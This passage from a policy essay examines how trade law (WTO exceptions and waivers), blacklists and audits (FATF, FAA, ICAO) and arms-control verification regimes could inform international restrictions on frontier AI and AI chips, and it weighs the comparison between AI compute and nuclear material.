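The closest precedent is the United States' ban in the 1990s on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and in 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against the ban. They accepted its purpose, but objected that the United States required other countries to adopt essentially the same rules as its own and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then began to accept programmes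 that were comparable in effectiveness, and offered to negotiate with everyone. Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the judges upheld the revised version.

A ban on uncertified AI could follow the same pattern. It would have a better chance if the certificate depended on results rather than on copying American or European law, and if any country could apply and appeal. The shrimp case relied on an exception for conserving natural resources. An AI ban would more likely rely on the exception for measures "necessary" to protect human life or health, which is a stricter test. Necessity would be harder to prove because there are no settled methods for evaluating models. Customers usually reach a model over the internet, so a tribunal might treat it as a service. The rules on services have similar exceptions, and a state must open its market only as far as it has promised for each kind of service.

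Limits on chip exports would fit more naturally under the WTO's national security exception, since the same chips have military uses. China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and the United States again denied that the WTO could judge matters of national security. A multilateral scheme would look less like a rival's embargo, but its members would be invoking a security exception against countries with which most of them had no dispute.

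Members could also ask the WTO for a waiver allowing them to restrict trade with non-members. The WTO granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to keep diamonds that finance rebel wars off the market. The scheme requires participating countries to trade rough diamonds only with one another. If WTO members can't reach consensus, a waiver needs the support of three quarters of them, which would be realistic for a scheme with wide membership but very hard for a club of rich countries. Nobody has brought a WTO case against the Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-parties, probably because nearly every possible complainant joined the treaty.

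### Lists, audits and what they changed

The best evidence that such pressure works comes from the Financial Action Task Force's public lists of countries with weak financial controls. In a 2019 article in *International Organization*, the political scientist Julia Morse compared listed and unlisted countries and found that listing significantly increased the number that made financing terrorism a crime. She argues that banks move business away from listed countries because they expect more risk and paperwork, so listing hurts a country even if no other government punishes it.

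In a 2021 study, International Monetary Fund economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold used data on 89 developing and emerging economies from 2000 to 2017 to estimate the effect of being placed on the Task Force's "grey list". They found that listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Countries are listed because of problems that might also worry investors, so the estimate depends on how well the statistical method separates the effect of listing from the effect of those problems. But even half the estimated effect would be large enough to concern a finance minister.

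Morse measures changes in the law, which is formal compliance. Practice appears to lag behind, based on the Task Force's own figures. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to use them effectively. The lists also put more pressure on small countries than on large ones. In 2016 the Task Force's evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible mark for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but the country did not appear on any list. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the law against American companies.

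Since 1992 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, has assessed whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO's standards. If an authority fails, its country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those airlines' flights as their own. India's cabinet approved hiring 75 inspectors days before the FAA downgraded the country in January 2014, and India regained its rating in April 2015. Mexico was downgraded in May 2021, changed its aviation law, and regained its rating in September 2023.

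ICAO's audits had a similar effect in Thailand. In 2015 ICAO published a "significant safety concern" about the Thai regulator, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. In these cases governments hired inspectors and re-examined companies, which is closer to changed behaviour than passing a new statute. But these are individual cases without a comparison group, so they don't establish how often the pressure works.

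The findings apply best to countries that want to buy AI or chips. For them, an AI list could work much as the financial one does, provided that chip suppliers, cloud companies or insurers had their own reasons to avoid uncertified countries. Banks had such reasons because regulators had already fined them for handling dirty money. AI companies' foreign partners do not yet face comparable pressure. The findings apply poorly to the United States, which applied the pressure in most of the aviation cases and escaped it in the financial case.

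One encouraging exception is the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. After two crashes killed 346 people, China grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, the European Union followed the next day, and the United States did so the day after that. Other countries were willing to reject an American certificate after those deaths, but it is doubtful that they would have done so because of a test result.

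### Five security agreements

Arms control offers evidence about the two countries that trade pressure barely affects. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses. For each, it describes the purpose, powers and decision-making, and a case in which a state broke the rules or was accused of breaking them.

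The gap between what states promised and what they did was widest where no one verified compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on states to report on themselves, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a member. The United States later rejected a proposed inspection system, partly to protect companies' confidential information. AI developers would raise the same objection.

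Inspections worked better, but not on their own. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's hidden nuclear sites in 2002. The agency's inspectors then confirmed violations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and Iran accepted strict limits in 2015. After the United States left the deal in 2018, inspectors confirmed that Iran was still complying at first, but Iran reduced its compliance as American sanctions grew. The inspectors' evidence had made the deal possible, but it could not sustain the deal after the United States withdrew.

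The START treaties show how verification between great powers can end. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases for years. Russia stopped allowing inspections in August 2022 and suspended New START six months later, mainly blaming Western support for Ukraine. Both countries promised to keep respecting the limits on weapons, but it became harder for either to confirm that the other was doing so. An AI agreement would be more vulnerable to this kind of quarrel, because a country that could no longer inspect its rival could assume that the rival's missiles would change little within a year, but not that its AI models would.

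Syria lost some of its rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention only after it had obstructed inspectors and killed people with chemical weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting countries coordinate controls on military and dual-use goods, decides by consensus, and Russia has faced accusations of blocking updates to its control lists. Any member of a chip agreement run by consensus could also block updates, and in this field a two-year-old list is already out of date.

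Wasil and colleagues conclude that strong verification has been vital to the agreements that have it. With only five cases, it is hard to tell whether strong verification makes agreements work or whether states accept it when they already want an agreement to work. Both may be true. Either way, the record gives little support for postponing inspections under an AI treaty until members trust each other more.

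### Is AI like nuclear material?

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear controls, a comparison that critics reject. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* denies that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked. Five countries had nuclear weapons when it took effect, and four more have acquired them since. The article credits American power, above all the promise to defend allies, with stopping others. The alliances certainly mattered, but three of those four countries, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before it tested a weapon. The record is stronger evidence that a treaty can't bind a determined outsider than that it fails to restrain its members.

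Other critics say that AI is software, which anyone can copy, while uranium is something inspectors can weigh. The usual reply, a strong one, is that large training runs need scarce chips. Belfield notes that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. By that measure, chips are easier to control than the equipment for making a nuclear bomb.

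Once somebody has AI chips, it is harder to tell what they are being used for than to tell how far an enrichment plant has enriched its uranium. Inspectors can take samples inside the plant, but the same chip can train a new model in the morning and answer customers in the afternoon without looking any different from outside. War on the Rocks draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily inspectors can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply it is integrated into ordinary industry. Biotechnology is difficult to police on both measures, since the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Frontier computing lies somewhere between uranium enrichment and biotechnology, because a large cluster is easy to spot but it is hard to see what it is doing.

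The computation needed for a given AI ability also falls every year, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb is roughly fixed by physics. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough. If that amount fell at the rate the MIRI draft assumes for computation, 100 grams would be enough after five years, and inspectors could not be expected to find it. Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train frontier models on scattered chips.

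The reply about scarce chips also applies only to training new models. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, considers a regime like the MIRI draft's. The paper would let people keep using today's models, which it does not regard as catastrophically dangerous. If someone trained a model that was catastrophically dangerous, inspectors would have to check which models chips were running as well as which they were training. Small clusters capable of running the dangerous model would also have to move into monitored data centres.
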